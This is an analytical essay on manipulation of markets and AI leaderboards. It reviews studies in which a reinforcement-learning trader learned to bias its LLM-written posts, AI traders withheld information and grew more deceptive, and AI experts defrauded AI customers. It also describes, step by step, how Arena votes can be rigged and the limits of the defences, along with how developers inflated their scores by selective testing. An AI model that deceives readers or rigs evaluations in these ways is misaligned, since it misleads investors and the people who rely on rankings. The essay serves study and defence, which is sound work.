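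An exchange can pause trading for everyone at once. Sellers then have to stop at the same time as buyers, which avoids the problem that Sacks and others created when they withdrew on their own. In 2013, trading in most individual shares paused for five minutes if the price dropped 10% within five minutes. The AP tweet moved large companies' shares by only about 1%, so it triggered no pauses.

A 1% threshold would have paused trading during the drop, but it would also have paused trading on many ordinary days. It might not have shortened the episode, because the S&P 500 recovered within three minutes and a five-minute pause at the bottom would have kept the false price in place for longer. The pause would still have protected anyone whose stop-loss order was about to go through.

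AI developers usually have more time than traders. If users complain that a model has got worse, engineers can spend a few hours trying to reproduce the fault, and the delay matters little unless the model is doing serious harm. Developers would lose this advantage if they let a program withdraw a model as soon as complaints passed a set number. This would work much like a stop-loss order, and anyone able to produce enough complaints could trigger a withdrawal.

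## A trading program that learned to bias its own posts

The promoters and hackers in the share-price cases acted deliberately. In February 2025 David Byrd of Bowdoin College tested whether a trading program could learn to behave like them without being told to. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* describes a simulated market in which a program could trade shares and post about them. The program's only goal was to increase the value of its holdings. When Byrd let it post, its average profit rose by about half.

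### The market and its two traders

Byrd built the market from the complete record of orders sent to Nasdaq on five days for nine heavily traded securities, including Apple, Tesla and SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. A simulated exchange replayed the orders and matched buyers with sellers. Two programs added their own orders, which could move the simulated price. The people behind the recorded orders could not react to the programs' orders or to the price changes they caused.

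The first program, the learner, used reinforcement learning. It tried actions, at first more or less at random, and came to favour those that led to higher rewards. About every 30 seconds it received data on its holdings and open orders, plus 20 recent snapshots of the bids and offers on the exchange. It then produced two numbers. The first, between −2 and 2, set how many thousand shares to buy or sell, within a limit of 1,000 shares held or owed. The second, between −1 and 1, set how positive to sound. The reward was the percentage change in its portfolio's value since its last action.

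The learner couldn't write, so Byrd turned the second number into a phrase such as "extremely negative" and passed it to Llama 3.2, a small language model from Meta. Llama, which had no information about what the learner owned, wrote a post in that tone about the latest orders. In one post, it wrote that Apple was heading for a "MAJOR MOONSHOT". In another, it accused unnamed traders of a pump and dump and complained about a sale of 10,000 shares that had never happened.

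The second program, which Byrd calls the sentiment agent, traded on the mood of the posts. Most of the posts it read came from a stock of over 500,000 that Llama had written in advance, in the voices of analysts and day traders. About once a minute, the agent took a random sample of recent posts. RoBERTa, another language model, labelled each one negative, neutral or positive and gave a confidence between 0 and 1. The agent added up the confidence for each label and traded according to the label with the largest total, on the assumption that prices would briefly follow the mood.

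Suppose a sample contains three negative posts with a confidence of 0.5 each and one positive post with 0.9. The negative total is 1.5 and the positive total is 0.9, so the agent sells. One more positive post at 0.9 would raise the positive total to 1.8, and the agent would buy instead. Byrd doesn't report how much of a typical sample the learner's posts made up, so the number of posts needed to change a trade is unknown.

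The learner could discover manipulation by accident. If it happens to choose a cheerful tone while it owns shares, the sentiment agent buys, the price rises slightly, and the learner's portfolio gains value. Training then makes the learner a little more likely to sound cheerful when it owns shares. This requires no understanding of what a post is or that anyone reads it. Byrd had found something similar in 2022, when a trading program discovered spoofing, the practice of placing orders one plans to cancel in order to fake supply or demand.

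### The effect of posting

Byrd ran the two programs together 180 times with the learner silent and 180 times with it posting. In the silent runs, the programs could affect each other only through their orders. Each result covers one hour of a trading day, although Byrd calls it daily profit. The table gives the average profit in dollars.

| Security | Learner, silent | Learner, posting | Sentiment agent, learner silent | Sentiment agent, learner posting |
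|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple (AAPL) | 570 | 893 | −15 | −14 |
| AMD | 437 | 1,200 | −43 | −50 |
| Amazon (AMZN) | 773 | 1,086 | −20 | −78 |
| Google (GOOG) | 742 | 299 | −57 | −67 |
| Intel (INTC) | 95 | 117 | −17 | −20 |
| Nvidia (NVDA) | 751 | 1,273 | 3 | 19 |
| Palantir (PLTR) | 33 | −15 | −44 | −36 |
| SPY | 568 | 1,032 | −64 | −42 |
| Tesla (TSLA) | 826 | 1,344 | 101 | 109 |
| **Average** | **532.87** | **803.04** | **−17.30** | **−19.75** |

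The learner's average profit rose from $532.87 to $803.04. This $270.17 increase is 50.7%, which Byrd gives as 50%. Profit rose for seven securities and fell for Google and Palantir. The sentiment agent's average loss grew by 14%, from $17.30 to $19.75.

So the learner gained about 110 times as much as the sentiment agent lost. Nearly all the extra money must have come from the replayed orders on the other side of the market. This doesn't rule out manipulation, since a real promoter also sells to people who never saw the posts. But if manipulation explains the gain, the sentiment agent's purchases must have moved prices enough to earn the learner $270 an hour while costing the agent very little.

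### Weaknesses in the evidence

Byrd concludes that the learner used its posts to push the sentiment agent into helpful trades. His evidence is the rise in profit, but profits varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation well over $1,000 for most securities. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the $270 gain would be about $197, and a gap that large would occur by chance in about one comparison in six. Comparing the same days in both conditions might strengthen the result, but there were only five days, and Byrd reports no significance test.

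Some other differences in his tables are just as large and have nothing to do with posting. The learner made an average of $164 on Tesla when it traded without the sentiment agent, and $826 when the agent joined the market and the learner stayed silent. That increase is bigger than the increase from posting for any security except AMD.

The learner's best runs barely improved with posting. For five of the nine securities, its highest profit with posting was within $10 of its highest profit without. If posts were moving prices in the learner's favour, its good runs should have improved too. The gain came mostly from having fewer bad runs, which could also happen if training had gone better in the runs with posting. The sentiment agent, which the posts supposedly harmed, did better on five of the nine securities when the learner was posting.

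Byrd does not report either of two more direct tests. One would check whether the learner sounded positive when it owned shares and negative when it was betting against them. The other would let it post to a feed that nobody read, to see whether its profit still rose.

Even if the effect is real, it might not occur outside the simulation. The learner trained five times on an hour of trading and was then tested on the same hour. Without the sentiment agent, it averaged about $518 on hours it had trained on and $20 on a half-hour period later in the day. Byrd did not report the posting results on data the learner had not trained on. The sentiment agent also followed a fixed rule, so it would have kept trading on the feed however much money it lost.

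The language model's small size matters less here because the posts went only to a classifier that checked their tone, and Llama 3.2 can write an excited post about Apple. Better writing would matter if people read the posts, or if programs checked whether the 10,000 shares had really been sold.

The experiment makes it plausible that a program that is built to make a profit and can post will learn to bias its posts. It does not estimate how much such a program could earn on a real exchange.

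### Other rewards that led to manipulation

Experiments where programs influence each other through trades provide firmer evidence that manipulation can emerge from a profit goal. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (2026), the economist Itay Goldstein describes simulations he ran with Winston Dou and Yan Ji. Several learning programs traded alongside momentum traders, who buy because a price is rising. After good news, the programs acted together, without communicating, to push the price above the share's true value. They then sold as it came back down, profiting at the momentum traders' expense.

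Only programs that could plan ahead learned to do this. Simpler programs, which only reacted to past results, instead learned to collude by trading less aggressively. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026), a single learner found a profitable way to manipulate prices without being given a model of how its trades affected them. It needed fairly little training data, as long as prices were not too volatile. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes an earlier case, a 2022 experiment by Shearer and colleagues in which a profit-maximising program learned to manipulate a financial benchmark.

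In all these experiments, the program that learned was a trader. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models instead. They had two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, write social-media posts about news articles. Simulated readers chose between pairs of posts, and the models trained on the winners. When training also used the readers' comments, the share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% for Qwen. For Llama it fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though Llama also became better at winning readers over. Rewarding popularity can evidently teach a model to make things up, but it doesn't always do so. The same concern arises when developers train chatbots on users' approval.

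### Readers that can doubt what they read

Byrd suggested replacing the sentiment agent with one that could learn when to ignore the feed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey published in November 2026, still cites his 50% figure but describes no repeat of the experiment with such an agent. The survey gives mixed evidence on whether AI traders follow the crowd. They herded less than people did in Federal Reserve experiments, but in TwinMarket, a simulation with up to 1,000 AI investors, optimism spread until it produced bubbles.

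*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) reports the closest test of readers that reason for themselves. Galanis ran 3,500 markets with eight language models. In each market, three AI traders received different clues to the answer to a yes-or-no question, then traded a security that paid 1 for yes and 0 for no. In some markets they could also post public comments. In 99% of markets, the traders tended to hold information back, posting far less than they wrote in their private notes. They became more deceptive after reading about the results of earlier markets. Yet allowing comments did not significantly change the accuracy of the final prices.

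That is encouraging, but these traders had a protection that buyers of a promoted share lack. The security paid out according to the true answer, so a trader gained nothing by persuading others of a falsehood unless he could also trade on it before the market closed. The traders also schemed poorly. They became more honest in rounds 3 and 6, as if the game were about to end, even when it ran for nine rounds. A program that had practised on the same readers thousands of times might be better at misleading them.

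AI readers did worse in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), where AI experts sold services to AI customers who knew less. Experts based on GPT-5.1 behaved dishonestly by default. They got away with widespread fraud even over repeated rounds, because the customers focused mostly on prices.

Some of the models' apparent scepticism may just be memory of past hoaxes, which would not help them against a new one. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) replayed real hoaxes, including the 2013 AP tweet, to three recent models. When the tweet appeared under its original name, Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in 28% of its decisions. In 98 of the 116 decisions where it didn't sell, it mentioned the 2013 hack or called the news a hoax.

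### How many manipulators it takes

A larger simulation gives some idea of how hard the attack is when readers have other information. In *WolfSociety*, Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues (2026) simulated societies of 100 to 2,000 investors who posted and traded for 30 days. Each honest investor had private information and limited attention, and trusted some senders more than others. The researchers instructed some of the others to run a pump and dump, so the simulation can't show whether manipulation would emerge without instructions. They counted a run as a collapse if the false information spread widely and either the price moved far from its proper level or the market came under severe strain.

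With 100 investors, the chance of collapse reached 50% when about five (4.7%) were manipulators. With 2,000 investors, it took 44 (2.2%). Twenty times as many investors therefore required only about nine times as many manipulators. One operator could run all 44 as fake accounts.

Doubling the average number of connections between investors lowered the proportion of manipulators needed for a collapse by 1.7 percentage points. Making investors more likely to follow others had almost no effect. In a second scenario, widely followed promoters recommended a stock while secretly selling it, and the collapse point came when manipulators made up between 0.3% and 1% of the society. A few manipulators with large audiences had more effect than many ordinary ones, as with the hijacked AP account.

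Most of Zhang and colleagues' investors followed written rules, and language models controlled only a few. When the researchers removed the language models, a smaller share of manipulators was still enough to collapse a larger society. Swapping in five other language models also made little difference. The results are therefore more informative about networks than about how persuasive a capable AI agent could be.

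### Catching a program that has no motive

A program like Byrd's could leave an even clearer record than the Atlas Trading promoters did, with the tone it chose for its posts stored beside every order. But the record would show only that tone and orders moved together. Manipulation law assumes that someone intends to mislead, as Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) points out. Here there might be no such person, as the title of Byrd's later paper, *The Accidental Pump and Dump* (2025), suggests.

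It is also debatable whether biased posts of this kind count as deliberate, though they do the same damage to people relying on the signal either way. Nobody chose the tone to deceive readers, but training would have kept it because of its effect on them.

The most obvious precaution is to stop the trading program from deciding how its posts sound. Byrd also suggests training it to follow rules about what it posts and when. Similarly, AI developers could prevent an agent that is rewarded for improving a model's public rating from submitting ratings itself.

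Detectors can work without establishing intent. *Hide-and-Shill* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that learns from what happens to a cryptocurrency's price after people discuss it. The reward for correctly judging a comment is about seven times as large if the price then doubles as if it rises by 10%, so the detector concentrates on posts that precede big moves. The paper's simulated promoter fills in 20 stock templates, so it is probably easier to catch than a program that learns. The method would also be hard to apply to votes on AI models, because no later price shows which votes were misleading.

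A detector can still help when the manipulator learns to avoid it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* also describes a 2020 experiment in which Wang and Wellman tested a spoofing program against detectors that kept improving. The program learned to evade them, but its fake orders then moved the price less.

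## Rigged votes on the Arena leaderboard

Arena hides the models' names, so a visitor who wants to promote one of them would not normally know which answer to vote for. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, tested how well this protects the ranking. They built a tool that recognised a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy for most of the 22 models they tried. In their simulations, an attacker using this tool could change a model's rank with roughly a thousand false votes.

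The team told Arena about the problem in August 2024, and three of Arena's developers became co-authors. No false vote from the study reached the public leaderboard, because the simulations ran offline on a copy of past votes. The same is true of the other vote-rigging experiments described here, so they show how false votes would affect the scores if Arena failed to stop them.

### Votes and interactions

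The simulation used about 1.67 million votes from 477,322 users. The attacker submitted a prompt, voted for the target model if the tool found it, and otherwise left without voting. Huang and colleagues therefore counted both "votes", which are the false votes for the target, and "interactions", which are all the prompts the attacker submitted, including those that led to no vote.

| Simulated move | Votes | Interactions |
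|---|---|---|
| 5th place to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th place to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th place to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129th place to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The two counts differ so much because most battles don't include the target model. Each battle shows two of the 129 models, so a given model appears in about one battle in 65. Min and colleagues count every interaction as a vote, so they say the same attack needs more than 10,000 votes to gain a single place. By the time they wrote, the site had over 190 models, so a given model would appear in only about 1% of battles.

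New models appear more often than that. In May 2025, the site, then called LMArena, had a policy of giving a new model five times the normal chance of selection until it had 3,000 votes. The top ten models had three times the normal chance. With 200 models, one of them new, the new model would appear in more than 4% of battles and an ordinary model in under 1%. An attacker would therefore meet a new model more often, while it has few honest votes to outweigh the false ones.

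Huang and colleagues write that moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but some moves in their own results took more. Lifting the fourth-placed model to third took 1,236 votes, and pushing the third-placed model down to fourth took 3,125. The third-placed model already had 77,509 votes, far more than its neighbours.

The attacker would probably also cast many votes by mistake. In 1,000 battles, the target appears in about 16, and a tool that detects it 95% of the time finds it in 15. If the tool wrongly flags 5% of the other 984 battles, it produces 49 false alarms, about three for every correct detection. Most of the study's totals come to about one vote per 65 interactions, so they seem to omit the false alarms. The mistaken votes would be spread over many models and would barely affect the target's score, but they would give Arena more strange behaviour to notice.

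### How a vote between two other models helps a third

An attacker can also change the target model's score without waiting for it to come up, by voting in battles between other models. This works because a model's Bradley–Terry score depends on its opponents' estimated strength.

Suppose an attacker wants to promote model A, which is just behind model B. Voters have never compared the two directly, but they have compared each with model C 100 times. A won 60 of its comparisons, which puts it 400 × log₁₀(60/40), or 70 points, above C. B won 62, which puts it 85 points above C. If C has 1,000 points, A has 1,070 and B has 1,085.

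The attacker now casts four votes for C over B, none of which involve A. B's record against C becomes 62 wins and 42 losses, worth only 68 points, so B drops to 1,068 and A overtakes it.

The effect would be weaker if voters had compared A and B many times, because those votes would directly measure the gap between the two models. On a large leaderboard, many pairs have few or no direct comparisons. The votes that Huang and colleagues used cover 6,895 of the 8,256 possible pairs among 129 models.

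Min and colleagues tested this kind of voting on about 1.7 million past votes for 129 models. They found that a few hundred rigged votes could move a model up the rankings. With 20,000 rigged votes, an attacker who voted only in the target model's battles raised it by an average of four places, and one who voted in every battle raised it by about ten.

In another test, the target never appeared in the attacker's battles. Voting only for the target achieved nothing, but voting on the other models still raised it five or six places. Arena therefore couldn't protect a model just by keeping it away from suspicious visitors. Even 100,000 honest votes cast at the same time reduced the gain by only about one place.

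These tests favored the attacker, who usually knew the name of every model. When the attacker could not identify the models in half the battles, the gain fell to between four and six places. The target also started in 92nd place, and Huang and colleagues' results suggest that low-ranked models are much easier to move than top-ranked ones.

Min and colleagues also ran a more realistic trial with 25 models and about 23,000 votes, in which the attacker had to identify the models and sometimes got them wrong. An attacker with the full record of past votes raised a model's rank by about five places on average, compared with three for an attacker with only the public scores. LMArena promised in its policy to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025 so that anyone could check the ranking, but this data would also help an attacker choose which votes to falsify.

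### The Borda count

The weakness is older than AI leaderboards. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) connects it to the Borda count, a voting system in which each voter ranks all the candidates. On each ballot, a candidate gets one point for each rival ranked below it, and the candidate with the highest total wins. Bradley–Terry rankings implicitly follow the same rule, because they order models by how often people would prefer each one to the others on average.

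Suppose five people rank models A, B and C. Three of them put B first, A second and C last. The other two put A first, B second and C last. With two points for each first place and one for each second, B beats A by 8 to 7. If A's two supporters falsely put B last, B loses two points and A wins by 7 to 6. They lied only about B and C, as the attacker did in the Bradley–Terry example, and still ranked A above B.

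A's supporters could do this only because C was on the ballot. Without C, B would have beaten A by three votes to two. So anyone who can add candidates to a Borda election may be able to change the winner without persuading any voters.

Both tactics occur in real elections. Kiribati uses the Borda count for some elections, and Fleisig and colleagues cite research that found voters and candidates exploiting it there. Nauru uses a version that gives a full point for first place, half a point for second, a third for third and so on, and the same tactics seem to work much less well there.

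Fleisig and colleagues looked for these weaknesses in a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. They allowed the attacker up to 10,000 false votes. This raised models by up to 20 places, and 23 of the 55 gained more than ten. A gain of two or three places usually took fewer than 2,000 votes. The easiest models to move were those just below a cluster of models with similar scores, because a few extra points could lift them past several rivals at once.

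They also tested an attack that needs no false votes. A model that is mediocre overall may be good at one kind of task, so its supporters can ask only for that kind of task and vote honestly. This raised models by up to 15 places. Extra prompts in Hungarian moved one model from 33rd to 18th. As few as 500 prompts changed some ranks. Although the votes are honest, this is still manipulation because the attacker chooses the prompts to change the ranking.

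A third attack added up to ten copies of a model that the target usually beat but its rivals beat less easily. This also raised targets by up to 15 places, in one case from 19th to 4th. Combining added copies with chosen prompts raised one model by 45 places, although only nine models gained more than ten. Ordinary visitors can't add models to Arena, so attacks that use copies are more of a concern with developers, who also test unreleased models there.

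The results for false votes assume that the attacker can identify the models. Fleisig and colleagues tested this separately. Their identifications were correct more than 80% of the time for most of the downloadable models, but only about 40–50% of the time for three of OpenAI's. The OpenAI figures are well below the 95% in the earlier study, though the tests differed.

### The cost of an attack

Huang and colleagues wrote down a formula for what an attacker would have to spend:

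cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × c_account + N × c_action + c_detector

N is the number of actions the attack needs, and m is the number the site allows per account. The brackets around N/m mean it is rounded up to a whole number of accounts. The other three terms are the price of one account, the price of one action, and the one-off cost of building the tool that recognises the target.

On a site with no defences, an attacker would need only one account, and each action would cost almost nothing. The attacker would pay little more than the cost of the tool, which Huang and colleagues put at no more than $440, excluding the attacker's own time. They note that Arena has always had some defences, so this figure does not represent the cost of rigging the real site.

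An example shows how a limit on each account changes the cost. The study is the source of two figures, the 18,000 interactions needed to move a model from fifth place to fourth and the $440 for the tool. The other figures are invented, including a price of a tenth of a cent per action.

| Limit per account | Price of an account | Accounts needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 | 1 | $459 |
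| 100 actions | $1 | 180 | $638 |
| 20 actions | $1 | 900 | $1,358 |
| 20 actions | $5 | 900 | $4,958 |

An attacker's cost is the number of accounts needed multiplied by the price of each, so a strict limit on votes per account and a high price per account each do little without the other. Even so, $5,000 is a small sum for a company that expects a higher rank to win it customers.

The table assumes a lifetime limit on each account's actions. A daily limit is weaker because the attacker can wait. An account allowed 20 actions a day can take 600 in a month, so 30 accounts could complete the attack for $488. Waiting would cause the attacker trouble only if the ranking changed in the meantime, as it often does when developers release new models.

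### How well the defences work

Huang and colleagues consider login the most effective way to make accounts more expensive. An attacker needs hundreds of email addresses or phone numbers, while an honest visitor usually has one already. They did not measure how much login would reduce manipulation, and they warn that people may behave differently once they are no longer anonymous. LMArena planned an optional login, according to its May 2025 policy, and Arena now offers free accounts. An attacker can still vote without logging in, so an optional login does little to stop one unless the site gives less weight to votes from people who have not logged in.

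Vote limits have a predictable effect on cost, but the right limit is hard to choose. Huang and colleagues suggest setting it at the median number of actions by an honest user, which would stop about half of honest users from doing as much as they wanted. The average user in their data had cast only three or four votes, so the limit would also restrict the enthusiasts who supply many of the votes. LMArena's policy instead limited daily votes from each IP address, which avoids the need for accounts but can penalise people who share an address.

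Bot checks raise the cost of each action an attacker takes. LMArena used one service to screen all its web traffic and another to check every chat and vote. None of these studies measured how many automated votes such checks stop. That number depends on how well the checks can tell a person from an AI agent.

Ignoring votes on reused prompts, or giving them less weight, would also raise the cost of each action. Huang and colleagues estimate that this would cost their attacker about $2.20 per action, or nearly $40,000 for 18,000 interactions. This estimated increase is far bigger than any in the table. But Min and colleagues found that their tool still worked on prompts that were new to it, so an attacker might avoid most of the expense. LMArena's policy mentioned a milder version of this defence, which reduced repetition among the most common 0.1% of prompts.

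Several defences screen for unusual voters. The simplest, from Min and colleagues, suspends anyone who makes the same choice many times in a row. Even with a limit of 100 repetitions, it removed 80% of the gain from an attacker who abstained whenever the target model was absent. The attacker can get round this rule by varying the votes.

A more sophisticated test from Huang and colleagues compares each person's votes with those of honest users and flags anyone whose pattern would be very unlikely by chance. It detected attackers who voted at random when the target was absent, but not those who followed the public ranking in those battles. Min and colleagues got a similar result with attackers who voted in every battle. When about a fifth of the votes were ordinary ones, the test detected only 20% of attackers, and the attackers as a group kept more than 85% of their gain.

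Huang and colleagues tried to catch the better-disguised attackers by publishing a slightly wrong ranking. Anyone who copied it would repeat its errors, and the site could look for them. Adding more noise to the scores made attackers easier to catch but also put more models in the wrong place. This seems a poor trade-off for a leaderboard, since readers would get a less accurate ranking all the time, even though there might be no attacker to catch.

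Any such test will also flag some honest users. Huang and colleagues set theirs to allow a 1% chance of wrongly flagging someone, which could mean nearly 4,800 people in a dataset of 477,322 users. Vote limits make the problem worse in one respect, because an account that casts only a few votes provides little data to test. Pooling the votes of accounts that share a connection or behave alike might help, but these experiments tested accounts one at a time.

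A site can discard unlikely votes instead of looking for bad voters. Min and colleagues tested a filter that threw out votes for models that would probably lose, based on past results. At the filter's strictest setting, their attack still raised a model six or seven places, compared with nine or ten at the loosest. But the filter also discards honest votes for the expected loser. If a model's early score was too low, the filter would reject some of the votes that should have corrected it.

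Fleisig and colleagues propose sorting prompts by language or topic and giving each group equal weight, to stop attackers from flooding the site with one kind of task. A thousand extra prompts in Hungarian, for example, would then not outweigh everything else. They also propose a more complicated formula in which each additional similar prompt counts less, but they test neither method. Equal weights could backfire because if Hungarian had 20 honest votes and counted as much as English, an attacker would need only a handful of false votes to control the Hungarian result. A sensible version would probably cap the influence of large groups without giving small ones the same weight.

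Fleisig and colleagues tested a different rule for aggregating votes, based on Nauru's voting system. It gives more weight to wins by strong models, so comparisons among weak models matter less. The largest gain from adding copies of a model fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. The new rule therefore prevented the most extreme results without making the typical model harder to promote.

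The new rule also changed the ranking when nobody was cheating. By the paper's measure of agreement, about 40 of the 1,485 pairs of models swapped order. These figures come from a blend of the old rule and the new one. With the new rule alone, the average gain rose to 4.39 places. Fleisig and colleagues chose the blend after comparing several on the same data. They tested it only against added copies, so it is unclear whether it would help against false votes.

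### From the simulations to the live site

Arena's main text leaderboard has many more votes than the datasets in these experiments. Fleisig and colleagues put the total at over 5 million, and Arena's own count in November 2026 was above 9 million. When Fleisig and colleagues varied the size of their dataset, the number of false votes needed for a given gain grew roughly in proportion. If that holds for the live site, a gain that took 2,000 votes out of 100,000 would take about 100,000 out of 5 million, or 185,000 out of 9.2 million. An attacker would find it much harder to hide that many votes.

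The estimate is rough because the live leaderboard also has many more models, and their scores are closer together, so a model may need fewer extra points to gain a place. The ranking can be fragile even without an attack. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes research that looked for the smallest set of ratings whose removal would change the top model. On most platforms, that set was less than 0.3% of the total. An outsider can't delete other people's votes, and the researchers used full knowledge of the data to choose which ones to remove, but the result shows how few votes can separate first place from second.

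The leaderboard's size also does little to protect newly listed models, which have few votes of their own. Arena's specialised leaderboards, such as those for code and search, have around 100,000 votes each, so Fleisig and colleagues' simulations apply to them more directly.

There is little public evidence that anyone has rigged the votes. In a note in Huang and colleagues' January 2025 paper, Arena said it did not know of any attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. Arena is in the best position to know, but it has an interest in the leaderboard's reputation, and a careful attacker's votes would look like honest ones. The note is also nearly two years old.

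The incentives have grown since then. In *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*, Constantin (2026) reported in June that sales of Arena's paid evaluation service had reached an annual rate of $100 million. These sales give Arena more money to spend on security and more to lose from a scandal. They are also a sign of how much developers care about the results.

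People with no connection to an AI company can also profit from rigged votes by betting on the ranking. Struct's *Will Meta have the top AI model on September 30*, a page that tracks prediction markets, lists three bets on the debut leaderboard score of Anthropic's next Claude Mythos model. Traders had traded about $312,000 on them. Bets like these suit a manipulator because they concern a new model and a few points can decide the outcome.

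Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* describes a similar concern about music. A song briefly topped a US Spotify chart while people were betting on it, and Spotify then removed more than 500,000 streams it considered artificial. There is no public proof that the bets and the streams were connected. Castle sells protection against bots, so it has a reason to emphasise the threat. It mentions Arena only as an example of a site such bettors might target.

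An anonymous poster has claimed online to have rigged Arena votes and made thousands of dollars betting on the result. Arena's team replied that its defences would defeat that kind of attack. These statements don't establish whether the votes counted, since the poster could have won the bets without influencing the result, and the defences could have failed on that occasion.

Arena could check a claim like this more easily than anyone else. It has said that it delays leaderboard updates so that staff can deal with problems by hand. During the delay, it could look for links between voters, such as the links that login records showed between the CTRL Group accounts. Outsiders can recalculate the scores from the published votes, but LMArena's policy described that data as model identities and votes, which would not show who cast them.

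## How model developers shaped their own Arena scores

In April 2025, Meta advertised a score that put its Llama 4 Maverick model second on the Arena leaderboard, but visitors had voted for a different version from the one Meta released. There is no sign that anyone cast a false vote, so a search for linked voters would probably have found nothing wrong with the score.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

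Meta released Maverick on 5 April 2025 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) credited "an experimental chat version" with 1,417 points on LMArena. Only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked higher. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), Meta's fine print described the experimental version as "optimized for conversationality". People could download only the ordinary version.

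LMArena then published more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version. That version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). When LMArena applied style control, which corrects for features such as length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. LMArena also tested the ordinary version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. Length and formatting therefore seem to explain only a small part of the difference. Voters may also have liked the experimental version's tone, or it may have given better answers.

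Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks the released model 15th of 101 models at launch, on an index built from other tests, so its low Arena rank doesn't show that it was bad.

A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained its models on test questions. LMArena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to please voters, though LMArena's rules had not explicitly forbidden what Meta did. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later admitted that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

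### Picking the best of 27 tests

Later that April, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena scores had a wider problem, because large developers could test many versions of a model under code names, see the scores privately and publish only the best. In a sample of 5,864 battles from January to March 2025, the researchers identified 27 unreleased models from Meta, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. They relied on what the models said about their makers, so they may have misattributed a few. The count also doesn't show how much Meta gained, because the researchers couldn't see the private scores.

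Testing many versions of a model raises the best score even if all the versions are equally good. After 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6.3 points. A single version has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard errors too high, but the chance that at least one of 27 versions does so is about 46%. On average, the highest of the 27 scores is two standard errors too high, or about 13 points.

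The table shows the expected gain, in points, from publishing the best score. In the last column, the versions differ in how much voters like them, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The 20-point figure is illustrative, because nobody outside the companies knows the real one.

| Versions tested | Equally good, 1,000 votes each | Equally good, 3,000 votes each | Different, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
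| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 18 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 32 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 42 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 47 |

For comparison, 26 points separated first place from tenth in November 2026.

Confidence intervals don't correct for publishing only the highest-scoring of several versions. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of a score and should miss the true value only one time in 20. For the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions, it misses about half the time. Arena now shows a "rank spread" beside each rank, giving the best and worst ranks that the intervals allow, but the spread doesn't correct for this selection either.

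Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model from the AI company Cohere. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlapped and the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, since identical models with intervals this wide would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But a developer who can publish the higher score and discard the lower one still benefits from ordinary noise.

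The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger Aya model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so voters probably preferred the higher-scoring version.

### How large the gain is, and whether it is a distortion

LMArena had a stronger case against the paper's headline figure, a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions. The figure came from a simulation and depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. By the method used for the table, a 100-point gain from ten versions requires a standard deviation of about 65 points. The revised paper describes a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions, which requires a standard deviation of about 27 points, although one of its summaries still gives the old figure.

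The two sides are much closer on the effect of luck alone. For 50 equally good versions with 3,000 votes each, LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points, while Singh and colleagues estimate about 18, using an approximation that somewhat overestimates the gain. The table's figure is 14.

Their larger disagreement is about versions that really differ. In the table's example, the best of 27 versions gains 42 points, of which about 38 reflect a real preference among voters and four are luck. Singh and colleagues count the whole gain as bias. LMArena considers the 38 points a sign that the leaderboard is working as intended, because it helps a developer find the version that people like best.

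This depends on what the score is for, so more votes could not settle it. The developer's search helps someone who wants the model that Arena's visitors prefer, but it could mislead someone who uses the score to judge which company builds better models, because a company with weaker models might win by testing more of them. The search also favours whatever Arena's voters happen to reward, which in Llama 4's case seems to have included emoticons.

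### Who was allowed to test

Singh and colleagues accused LMArena of having an "unstated policy" that gave a few preferred companies this advantage. LMArena replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. It said any developer could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for, and that large companies submitted more because they built more. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

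Cohere is a poor example of equal access because the researchers say it had tested nothing privately until they began their experiments. Many of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the outcome.

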